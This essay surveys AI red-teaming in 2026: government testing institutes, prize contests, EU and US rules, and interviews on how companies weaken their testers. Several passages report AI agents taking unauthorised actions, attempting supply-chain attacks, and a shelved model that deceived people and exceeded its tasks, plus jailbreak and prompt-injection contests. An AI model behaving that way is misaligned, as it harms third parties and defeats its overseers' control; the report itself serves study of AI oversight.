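In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes plans to work with CAISI on shared datasets and methods for adversarial testing. Microsoft also agreed to work with AISI on testing safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

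But the US institute, CAISI, became less open as it signed more agreements. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Under the order, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency were to set up a classified testing process, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

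In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the White House had removed two CAISI directors and that CAISI had taken down documents about its agreements with companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that no law defined CAISI's responsibilities, including managing these agreements.

The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others think a closer link to the president could bring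 it influence and money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

American politics also affected testing in Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without giving it to AISI. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Companies were again free to share models early, though they were still not required to.

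UK AISI has continued to publish its own evaluations. Outsiders have also tested how companies monitor their own AI agents, as AISI did in work it described in July 2026.

Testing more capable agents can now harm people outside the experiment. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report and later an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in outside testers' environments, where a configuration mistake had given its models access to the public internet. Both organisations responded by reviewing or tightening the security of their tests. Testers with deep access to a powerful agent therefore need a secure place to run it, which smaller testers may struggle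 to afford.

### How independent outside testers are

The company usually chooses the testers, decides how long they have and controls much of what the public learns. It could pick experts who are unlikely to embarrass it, give good experts too little time, or change the model after testing ends. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it reports outside assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant. Companies also help shape the standards for outside testing. OpenAI offered recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

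Testers who hope to be invited back have a reason to word their criticism gently, even if everyone acts in good faith and nobody asks them to. That reason is stronger for testers who depend on a few AI companies for work.

Companies have a selfish reason to hire good testers, since a jailbreak that the testers miss may become public soon after release. This incentive is strongest for failures that outsiders can easily see and post online, and weaker for subtle bias or bad medical advice, which may harm users for months before anyone notices a pattern.

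Bringing back the same testers solves part of the problem, because they can check whether old fixes still work and don't have to relearn how the system is built. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that continuing work with the institutes uncovered more than a single test could. A company that suddenly excludes a regular tester may also have to explain why, as the attention to Mythos 5.1 showed. But a long relationship can make testers reluctant to lose access, so it improves their knowledge more reliably than it protects their independence.

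Testers who publish their own findings offer a better safeguard. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, Astra had never attacked the systems around it. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results can be right, but someone who had read only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a picture of Astra.

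AISI could publish that finding partly because it is publicly funded and doesn't need OpenAI as a customer. The American institute was also publicly funded, but it stopped publishing. Government testers can be independent of the companies and still depend on politicians, so it helps to have several testers who get their money from different sources and can't all be silenced by the same people.

Companies could make outside tests easier to judge by publishing who did the testing, which version they tested, how long they spent and whether the company reviewed their report. Ahmad and colleagues list several of these as details a developer might disclose. They also argue that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. Voluntary testing provides neither, and a company can still release a model after a tester has told it the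 model is unsafe.

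## The view that expert testing continues whatever the public does

Because most outside testing is voluntary, companies could cut it back if people stopped posting jailbreaks and the subject dropped out of the news. There is a reasonable argument that they would carry on anyway. It has four premises:

1. Companies pay professional testers by salary, contract or prize, whether or not strangers post jailbreaks.
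2. New models, customers' demands and legal duties keep creating a need for tests.
3. Professionals have access that the public lacks, so they don't need the public's discoveries.
4. Enough skilled people will go on wanting to do the work.

If all four are true, experts would keep probing how models behave even if public jailbreaking faded away.

This version combines points that different people make separately, several of them made by companies that sell testing. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh startup that tests models for the largest AI developers, advertises in *Test Safety at Scale* that it keeps working between a customer's releases and that its testers use unpublished attacks. HackerOne argues in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that red-teaming and bug bounties are "no longer optional" for advanced AI systems. Both companies make money if customers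 agree, so their claims need checking against other evidence.

### Who pays the testers

Employees on a red team are paid whether or not anyone posts a jailbreak that month, and contractors have similar protection while their contracts last. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations to try to get past all of its defences, as a determined, well-resourced attacker would.

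Companies also fund prizes for red-teaming. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched Arena, its online platform for red-teaming contests, with a prompt injection competition offering $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

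It was Gray Swan's largest contest, but others have offered similar sums. The security firm CrowdStrike announced a $100,000 game in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), and Snyk, another security firm, lists an OpenAI contest with a $500,000 prize pool. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million over 19 contests since September 2024, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

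These sums look less generous per entrant. Gray Swan's first contest, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes, or about $63 per person.

In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with UK AISI to see whether entrants could make 22 anonymous models misbehave in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 of the "thousands" of entrants shared $171,800 in prizes. Even if only 2,000 people entered, more than nine in ten won nothing, and the average per entrant was about $86. The top ten together won roughly $53,700, or 31% of the money, and the other 151 winners averaged about $780. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, so the sponsors paid less than ten cents in prizes per attempt.

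The competitor who won the most money, $9,262, placed fourth under the name "Clovis Mint". Most of it came from extra prizes for feats such as being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. Gray Swan later introduced him as Kameron, who worked in application security at the games company Blizzard. He is almost certainly the Kameron Bettridge in Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, a Blizzard security engineer who had made $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. He seems to have earned most of that in a single month.

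Prizes therefore buy a huge number of attempts cheaply, but they can't support many full-time testers. Most entrants need another income and can stop when they lose interest. Bettridge told Forbes he started jailbreaking models for fun. Sponsors can stop easily too. If the four companies behind the October contest split the cost equally, each paid $75,000, a small sum for a large AI developer.

Salaries and contracts make expert testing steadier than public effort, but executives can cut the budgets that fund it. Public jailbreaks embarrass companies and remind executives why they employ testers. If people stopped posting them, finance departments might question the need for a red team. Expert testing will continue in the short term whatever the public does, but this is less certain over several years.

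However, companies have reasons unrelated to hobbyists to keep paying for expert testing. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. To comply, Anthropic cut off both models for all customers, though it called the dispute a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

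The administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. But other AI companies have seen a rival lose all access to its best models after one claimed jailbreak, which gives them a strong commercial reason to look for the next jailbreak themselves.

### New models and customers

Every new model needs its own tests, because changes in training or safeguards can reopen an old weakness or create a new one. Gray Swan runs new releases through its own benchmarks and publishes the results. Its reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 covered five models, three from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI. By early December its tracker had 78 such reports. If companies keep releasing models at this pace, testers are unlikely to run out of work.

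Customers add to the demand for testing. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system will want evidence that a stranger can't take over the agent, even if nobody has posted a method online. Investors seem to expect many such customers. Gray Swan raised $40 million to expand its products for businesses, according to its *Latest News*. Those products include automated testing and software that monitors models in use, so the investment isn't only in human testing.

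### Legal duties in Europe

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Companies can meet this duty by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

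The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text.

Companies that sign this chapter commit to assessing a model's "systemic" risks before they put it on the market. These include help with weapons or cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and people losing control of a model. The code lists red-teaming as only one of several possible ways to evaluate models, along with methods such as benchmarks and simulations. But signatories also commit to testing how well their safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, which would be hard to do without some form of red-teaming. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more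 thoroughly it has to test that safeguard.

Under the code, testers should also have relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also go ahead without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

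Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release. They can choose how, and suggested methods include bug bounties and watching public forums. They also commit to giving some independent evaluators free access and not retaliating against them for publishing what they find. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms would give evaluators more freedom than many non-disclosure agreements do.

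In its summary of the code, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a requirement for "frequent red-teaming". This means that signatories must check often whether intruders could get into their computer systems and buildings. These checks help protect against someone stealing a model, but they don't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

Regulators also need enough staff to check what companies tell them. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office to grow to 100 people, and warned that its staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines. If the office can't examine companies' evaluations closely, a company could meet its duty with mediocre testing.

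### The voluntary American system

The US executive order of June 2026 creates much less demand for red-teaming. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

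Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. Under the order, this section cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval process. The law firm King & Spalding noted Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

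The order's testing provisions concern what a model can do and don't mention whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Government testers could find that a model is very good at hacking without checking whether a member of the public could get it to hack a hospital. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, but companies take part in those voluntarily too.

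The premise about legal duties is therefore much stronger in Europe than in the United States. A company that wants to sell an advanced model in the EU has to do adversarial testing even if the public stops trying to jailbreak models. But the law is aimed at severe risks, so a company could comply and still do little to find out whether its chatbot gives bad advice to someone who is grieving.

### What professionals learn from the public

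Professionals can find attacks without help from public posts. Government testers used unprotected models and classifier scores, which ordinary users never see, to find universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards.

Gray Swan's public Arena is open to anyone, but all the models there have safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where the models sometimes have no safeguards. It vets the participants in the private arenas and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. They can learn what a model can do before trying to get past its defences.

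Both kinds of arena use simulated environments, so that an agent can be tricked into sending money or leaking files without harming anyone. Gray Swan and outside testers first attack the environments to see whether an agent could escape, and Gray Swan then monitors the agents. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company looks for signs that an agent has found an unknown software flaw and broken out. A human participant also has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

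Even with their access, professionals borrow many ideas from outside. Gray Swan draws attacks for its own tests from its public contests. After the spring 2025 contest, it gave the sponsoring AI companies the full set of attacks so they could try them on their next models. The entrants had permission, but many came from the same hobby as the people who post jailbreaks online.

A public post about one developer's chatbot may also be useful to another developer's red team, because attacks designed for one model often worked on others in the spring 2025 contest. Gray Swan published a long interview with Clovis Mint about his tactics and failures. In *My First AI Red Team* (2026), a newcomer to one of the company's events describes preparing by reading online about how people attack models. That is one person's experience, but reading online is a natural way to learn a skill that few universities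 teach.

Contests also delay the spread of knowledge about attacks. At a 2025 contest linked to DEF CON, Gray Swan told entrants to keep successful jailbreaks secret until at least 30 days after it ended. This gives companies time to respond before others can copy the attack. It also means professionals may know about a technique well before it becomes public.

Companies seldom reveal where a tester got an idea, so it is hard to measure how much professionals rely on public posts. The effect of losing those posts would also depend on why they stopped. If public attackers gave up because models had become too hard to break, professionals would lose some leads but would also have fewer people to keep up with. It would be worse if the attackers carried on without posting, because professionals would lose the leads and still face the attacks. An outsider could easily mistake this second case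 for the first.

Professional red-teamers could keep working without the public's discoveries, but they would probably miss some attacks that they now learn about from the public, so the claim that they don't need those discoveries is too strong.

### Whether there will be enough testers

When Gray Swan launched Arena in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots, and contestants found it fairly easy to jailbreak models from every company. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

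Fredrikson told Kahn that the work has since become more technical. Models are harder to break, and many are now agents, so a tester may have to set up a realistic environment before attacking. As a result, he said, fewer people are both able and willing to red-team the most advanced models.

Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, judging by the membership of its Discord channel. The number hasn't fallen, but Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said the company had worked hard to keep people involved. "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking," he said. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in describing skilled testers as scarce, because it sells access to them. But it also advertises the size of its community, so the admission was rather awkward.

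Membership counts don't show how many people can do the work. Gray Swan listed more than 6,600 members on an older version of its site and now advertises more than 23,000, but these figures may include people who joined for a weekend and never came back. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more useful figures. Of the 4,508 people who attacked its models, 1,179, or about a quarter, broke one at least once. The number who can regularly break the best-defended models must be smaller still.

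Gray Swan is trying to train more testers. In June 2025 it started Proving Ground, a series of weekly challenges in jailbreaking, attacks through images and the manipulation of agents. Participants build a public record of their successes that they can show to employers. The redesigned Arena adds training certificates and beginners' challenges that stay open between major contests. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even one without a technical background, could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

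The best entrants can get paid work. The top ten in the spring 2025 contest won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. By June, Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from its entrants. Clovis Mint became one of its red-team engineers while keeping his job at Blizzard. The company later said it had helped dozens of participants find contracts and jobs, and that writers, lawyers and students were among its best testers. Under the new system, it can invite top performers to work on real tests for its customers.

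This is good evidence that amateurs can become professionals, but it also means the profession depends partly on the public hobby. If fewer people jailbreak chatbots for fun, fewer will discover that they are good at it. Recruitment may also shrink the public scene, since a talented jailbreaker who joins a private arena has to keep quiet about what happens there.

Companies could respond to a shortage of testers by paying more or by replacing some testers with automated attackers. Many security engineers already know how to attack ordinary software, and better pay would persuade some of them to learn how to attack models, though ten dollars a challenge probably wouldn't be enough. The supply of testers is likely to last if companies are willing to pay for it, so this premise depends on the one about money.

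### Why continued testing may still fall behind

Some expert testing will probably continue, because large developers have permanent staff for it, a serious jailbreak can drive away customers, and European law requires adversarial testing of the most advanced models. Open contests and American government testing are much less certain to survive a loss of interest.

But all four premises could be true while testers fell further behind. Suppose a company has ten testers and five products, and a year later it has the same ten testers but twenty products. The testers are as busy as ever, but each product gets a quarter of the attention it used to. Attackers may also have become faster.

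OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduced an automated red-teaming system and described existing approaches as a bottleneck because they can't scale with the models. The company had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it was presenting its own solution, but a developer with a large testing programme has little to gain from exaggerating that programme's weaknesses.

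Finding more attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack. A red team that collects thousands of successful attacks may have found only slight rewordings of the same one. Its reports would look productive, but an attacker with a new idea could still get through.

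When Gray Swan launched Arena, it called professional engagements important but argued that nobody can predict from them what will happen once a model is released. The company was promoting public contests at the time, but professional testing is smaller in scale. A team given the 20 business days suggested in the European code has about a month with a model, whereas the public may have it for a year.

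The code contains something close to a duty to keep pace. Signatories commit to being at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. To meet that standard, a company has to know how good those people are, which will be harder to find out if they stop posting their methods.

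## The view that companies weaken their own red teams

A company can employ red-team testers but make sure they find very little by calling them in a week before launch, giving them a short list of things to check, or hinting that bad news would be unwelcome. Critics think companies will often be tempted to do this, because they both pay for the testing and have to deal with any problems the testers find.

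### What a finding costs

A serious finding can delay a launch, force engineers to rebuild finished work and embarrass whoever approved the design. An undiscovered flaw causes the company no trouble until someone exploits it, and even then much of the damage may fall on other people.

Suppose a flaw would cost $1 million to fix before launch. If the company leaves it alone, there is a 10% chance that someone will exploit it and do $20 million of damage, of which the company would have to pay $5 million. The expected damage is $2 million, so the flaw is worth fixing. But the company's own expected loss is only $500,000, so it saves money by leaving the flaw in, and saves more if it never pays anyone to look for flaws. These numbers are invented, and fixing the flaw would save the company money if it had to pay for more than half of the damage.

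Test results can also be used against a company in court. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, was an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. He cited the company's own tests, in which its AI chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Other companies' lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to run such tests, although a court might have even less sympathy for a company that had never checked.

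Competition can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and of a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The clause has a reasonable defence, since holding back a fairly safe model may do little good once a rival has released a dangerous one. But the clause also means a careless company can weaken the position of testers at a more careful one.

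### Interviews with testers in China

Companies don't always act on their incentives, and testers' accounts can help show whether they do. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. Five were internal red-teamers at technology companies, and three were engineers who also did some red-teaming. Two worked for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. The rest were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert on risk and crisis management.

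Their products included a psychological therapy chatbot, an educational system for schoolchildren and an app for trying on clothes and makeup virtually. Only two participants were women. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and asked them to recommend others. After two trial interviews, they held 15 more, which averaged 46 minutes and covered daily work, relations with other departments and reactions to harmful material.

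Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Findings are harder to act on when testing starts late. If testers object to a basic design choice during planning, developers can change it, but after a year of work the same change could delay the launch.

Ren and colleagues identified three patterns that limit what testers find or what happens afterwards. They called them resistance, "mediocracy" and inertia.

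### Bosses who want the defenders to win

Ren and colleagues use "resistance" to describe cases where testers find a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the necessary change. One tester at an outsourcing firm described how his team attacked weather prediction software, got into the system behind it and paused weather sensors connected to the AI. They also generated fake reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches. Managers liked the reports at first and thought they might work as social media promotion.

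The managers later ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders. Various leaders hinted that the team's approach was unsustainable, and the testers disabled the monitoring features that their attacks needed. The defenders could not fix the underlying weakness.

Some of this may have been innocent, since a manager who learns that testers have switched off a weather system's sensors might reasonably want them to stop at once. But that wouldn't explain why the managers wanted the defenders to win, and the weakness was still there afterwards.

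Another tester at an outsourcing firm said his boss began hinting on the fifth day of a test that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In a government project he described, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. The difference in rank was probably a bigger problem than the difference in numbers. A smaller team can still succeed, because an attacker may need only one way in while defenders have to protect everything. But a junior tester needs strong evidence, and some courage, to tell seventeen senior colleagues that their design is broken. In another case, four part-time interns made up the whole red team.

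The tester of the virtual try-on app described a similar tension. Early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Her team had one advantage, because Apple could refuse to sell the app, and it is much harder for a product director to overrule Apple than to overrule a junior tester.

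### Testing from a list

Ren and colleagues use the word "mediocracy" for an organisation that fixes only the worst problems, mainly to avoid punishment. One internal tester worked on an AI system that commented on people's posts on a large social media platform. He and three colleagues divided up a list of forbidden keywords and monitored the system for them. They discussed only the assigned words, with no broader goal.

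The expert on risk and crisis management had a similar experience with a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled the list, so part of its purpose was probably political.

It is easy to check a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden words, and a manager can then report that the system passed. But a chatbot could encourage a teenager to skip meals without using any of those words, or fail the test by using one in a sensible warning. Testers with time to explore would notice both problems, which testers with only the list might miss.

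A tester at an online shopping company explained this approach by saying that regulators were unlikely to single out her company, because safety violations were common in the industry. She said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant, since a safer product would give customers a worse experience. If every company reasons this way, each will try to be only slightly more compliant than the worst one.

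She also thought that market leaders were freer to care about security, while companies trying to catch up concentrated on avoiding mistakes and attracting users. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies behind the leader will tend to use their limited computing power to improve their models rather than to test their safety.

One organisation in the study, the company behind the therapy chatbot, did more than the minimum. It arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when testers showed signs of distress. The engineer who described this saw it as a duty, because the testers were helping the company.

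### Insiders who follow familiar paths

Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to describe testers finding little because their situation discourages them from looking hard. A university researcher explained that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to search for bugs along the same lines, so they run into the defences that the developers expected them to attack.

Inside knowledge can help a red team, as it helped government testers get past Anthropic's classifiers. But those testers worked for a different organisation and had no part in the design. An employee who works alongside the designers every day may pick up their assumptions as well as their knowledge.

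Managers can also narrow the search by demanding novel attacks. The risk expert's manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid attacks already documented online, reasoning that engineers would have fixed those. That assumption is risky because an old attack can start working again when a model changes.

Outside experts can miss problems too. Psychologists helped design the therapy chatbot, but standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed some users when a chatbot sent them. The psychologists knew about therapy but had less experience of how people behave when they receive it from a machine.

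Few of the testers used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. When interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, one tester mentioned people who easily believe others, another mentioned teenagers, and the tester of the try-on app mentioned only the platform's consumers.

### How much the interviews can show

This is a small study in one country, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. People recruited through one another may also have similar complaints. The researchers interviewed the testers but not the managers or defenders they described, and a tester whose work a manager has rejected may be too quick to blame the manager.

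The two clearest accounts of pressure to let the defenders win came from people at outsourcing firms. They may therefore be better evidence that contractors fear upsetting clients than that companies weaken their in-house red teams. That would still be a problem, because companies often hire outsiders to get a more independent opinion.

Chinese companies also work under different rules from American and European ones, and most of the products in the study were narrow-purpose applications. The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but they can't show how common the pressures are or whether they affect the red teams at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

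Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the study at those companies. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work from researchers. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, and Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so people who run the testing recognise the problem too.

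### Who does the work and what it does to them

Companies can also weaken red-teaming by treating red-teamers badly. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, compare red-teaming with content moderation, in which people review violent, sexual or hateful posts for social media companies. They worry that AI companies will repeat the social media companies' mistake of giving unpleasant work to contractors with little job security. Their essay draws on earlier research, not on inside information from Microsoft.

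Employees usually have the best conditions, though they may not be able to refuse an assignment or discuss their concerns publicly. Companies also send some of the work to outside vendors, often overseas. In an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to make a chatbot behave badly and then rate its answers. Some experts receive credits for using the model, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money, and volunteers at public events receive nothing.

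Short time limits can distort red-teaming results. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for each task. In one exercise, some kept returning to the same kind of attack because it quickly produced harmful answers. This was sensible given the time they had, but it left more difficult risks untested. Subject experts usually had more time, and two exercises that used them lasted six or seven months.

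The work can also be upsetting. A tester may have to imagine being a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, plan what that person would do and then read the result. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested a motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They warn that such work could cause "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own values, even for a good reason.

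Researchers know much more about content moderators than about red-teamers. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but when Gillespie and colleagues wrote, there was too little research to say how often red-teamers do. Gillespie and colleagues recommend warnings, breaks and the right to opt out, but doubt that offering therapy is enough. Organisers of the 2023 contest at DEF CON provided therapists, and when nobody used them, took this as a sign that the event was safe. Participants may instead have been reluctant to leave a hacking contest to see a therapist.

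Most companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological support, and Ren and colleagues quote a tester who said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". At the online shopping company, men at first did most of the work on AI-generated pornography. Some found it distressing, and instead of reducing the burden, managers gradually replaced them with women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit.

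Hundreds of contractors for Meta did similarly grim work, posing as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to a WIRED investigation reported in Constantin's *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (2026). One round of testing in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation. Many prompts imitated children in distress, and workers copied the replies into a spreadsheet.

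The companies that made the chatbots didn't know about the project, so it wasn't red-teaming in the sense of an authorised attack. Meta defended it as responsible and standard in the industry, and said it didn't train its own AI on the results. Meta had no financial reason to go easy on its rivals' products.

### The charge of security theatre

The title of Feffer and colleagues' 2024 study includes the phrase "security theatre", which means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Their accusation is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk.

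The six cases were tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with the DEF CON contest. Testers found problematic behaviour in every case, but none of the exercises led a company to withhold a model. Companies proposed or made various fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether they had worked.

Feffer and colleagues also argue that internal testers may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest. External testers are more likely to recommend it but often can't make the company follow their advice. A team that includes both could help, if the company also had to disclose what the team recommended and how it responded.

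The cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news about red-teaming, and companies are much more likely to publicise tests of a model they have released. If a company had quietly abandoned a model after a bad result, the search would probably have missed it. The red-teaming was also not just for show, since in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed.

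Companies now have to disclose more than they did in 2024. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice. According to CIO Dive, the California law requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, and the European code calls for technical documents that EU officials can review.

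These rules address part of the complaint about missing standards. But the public can't learn what a company's testers found from its description of how it manages risk. EU officials may learn more from the technical documents.

Some developers also start testing earlier than the organisations in the Chinese study. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models during research, testing their alignment before or during internal use, and adding protections against misuse for public release. Problems that OpenAI finds early should be easier to fix, and managers should have less reason to resist fixing them.

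### When findings stop a release

The best reply to the critics is that a company sometimes withholds a valuable product because of its own test results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without asking for further directions.

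This decision meant holding back a model that people expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The fault was closely related to that strength. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

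However, the alignment tests behind the decision were broader than red-teaming. They covered how the model behaved while doing its work, including whether it deceived people or exceeded its instructions, which a model can do without anyone attacking it. The case is good evidence that a company's own safety tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a red team's report of a jailbreak could.

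OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while technology companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so shelving a model was easier than it would have been for a company with nothing else to offer.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused training that summer. The pause is weaker evidence against the critics because it followed an accident rather than a tester's warning.

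Companies more often change a product in response to red-team findings than cancel it. OpenAI's limits on GPT-4o's voices and Microsoft's stricter image filter took fairly little effort, but Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers exposed a basic weakness. The managers of the Chinese weather project had told their testers to stop after the same kind of finding.

### When executives overrule a warning

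Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents in the New Mexico case. The allegations, described in LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, come from one side of a lawsuit, and the safety staff may not have been red-teamers. But if the account is right, Meta's staff had identified the risk and Zuckerberg decided to go ahead anyway.

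Another Meta case may have ended better. Tests found that an unreleased Meta product didn't protect children from exploitation, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). A bad result before release can be a sign that testing is working, because the company can still fix or abandon the product. A high failure rate in a leaked test therefore isn't enough to show that a company ignored its testers, since that also depends on what the company did next.

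New Mexico's lawsuit revealed the warnings about Meta's AI companions. Most disagreements between testers and executives never reach a court, and companies seldom announce that they have overruled their staff. They have much more reason to publicise a decision to hold back a dangerous model, so the public record probably makes executives look more willing to listen than they are.

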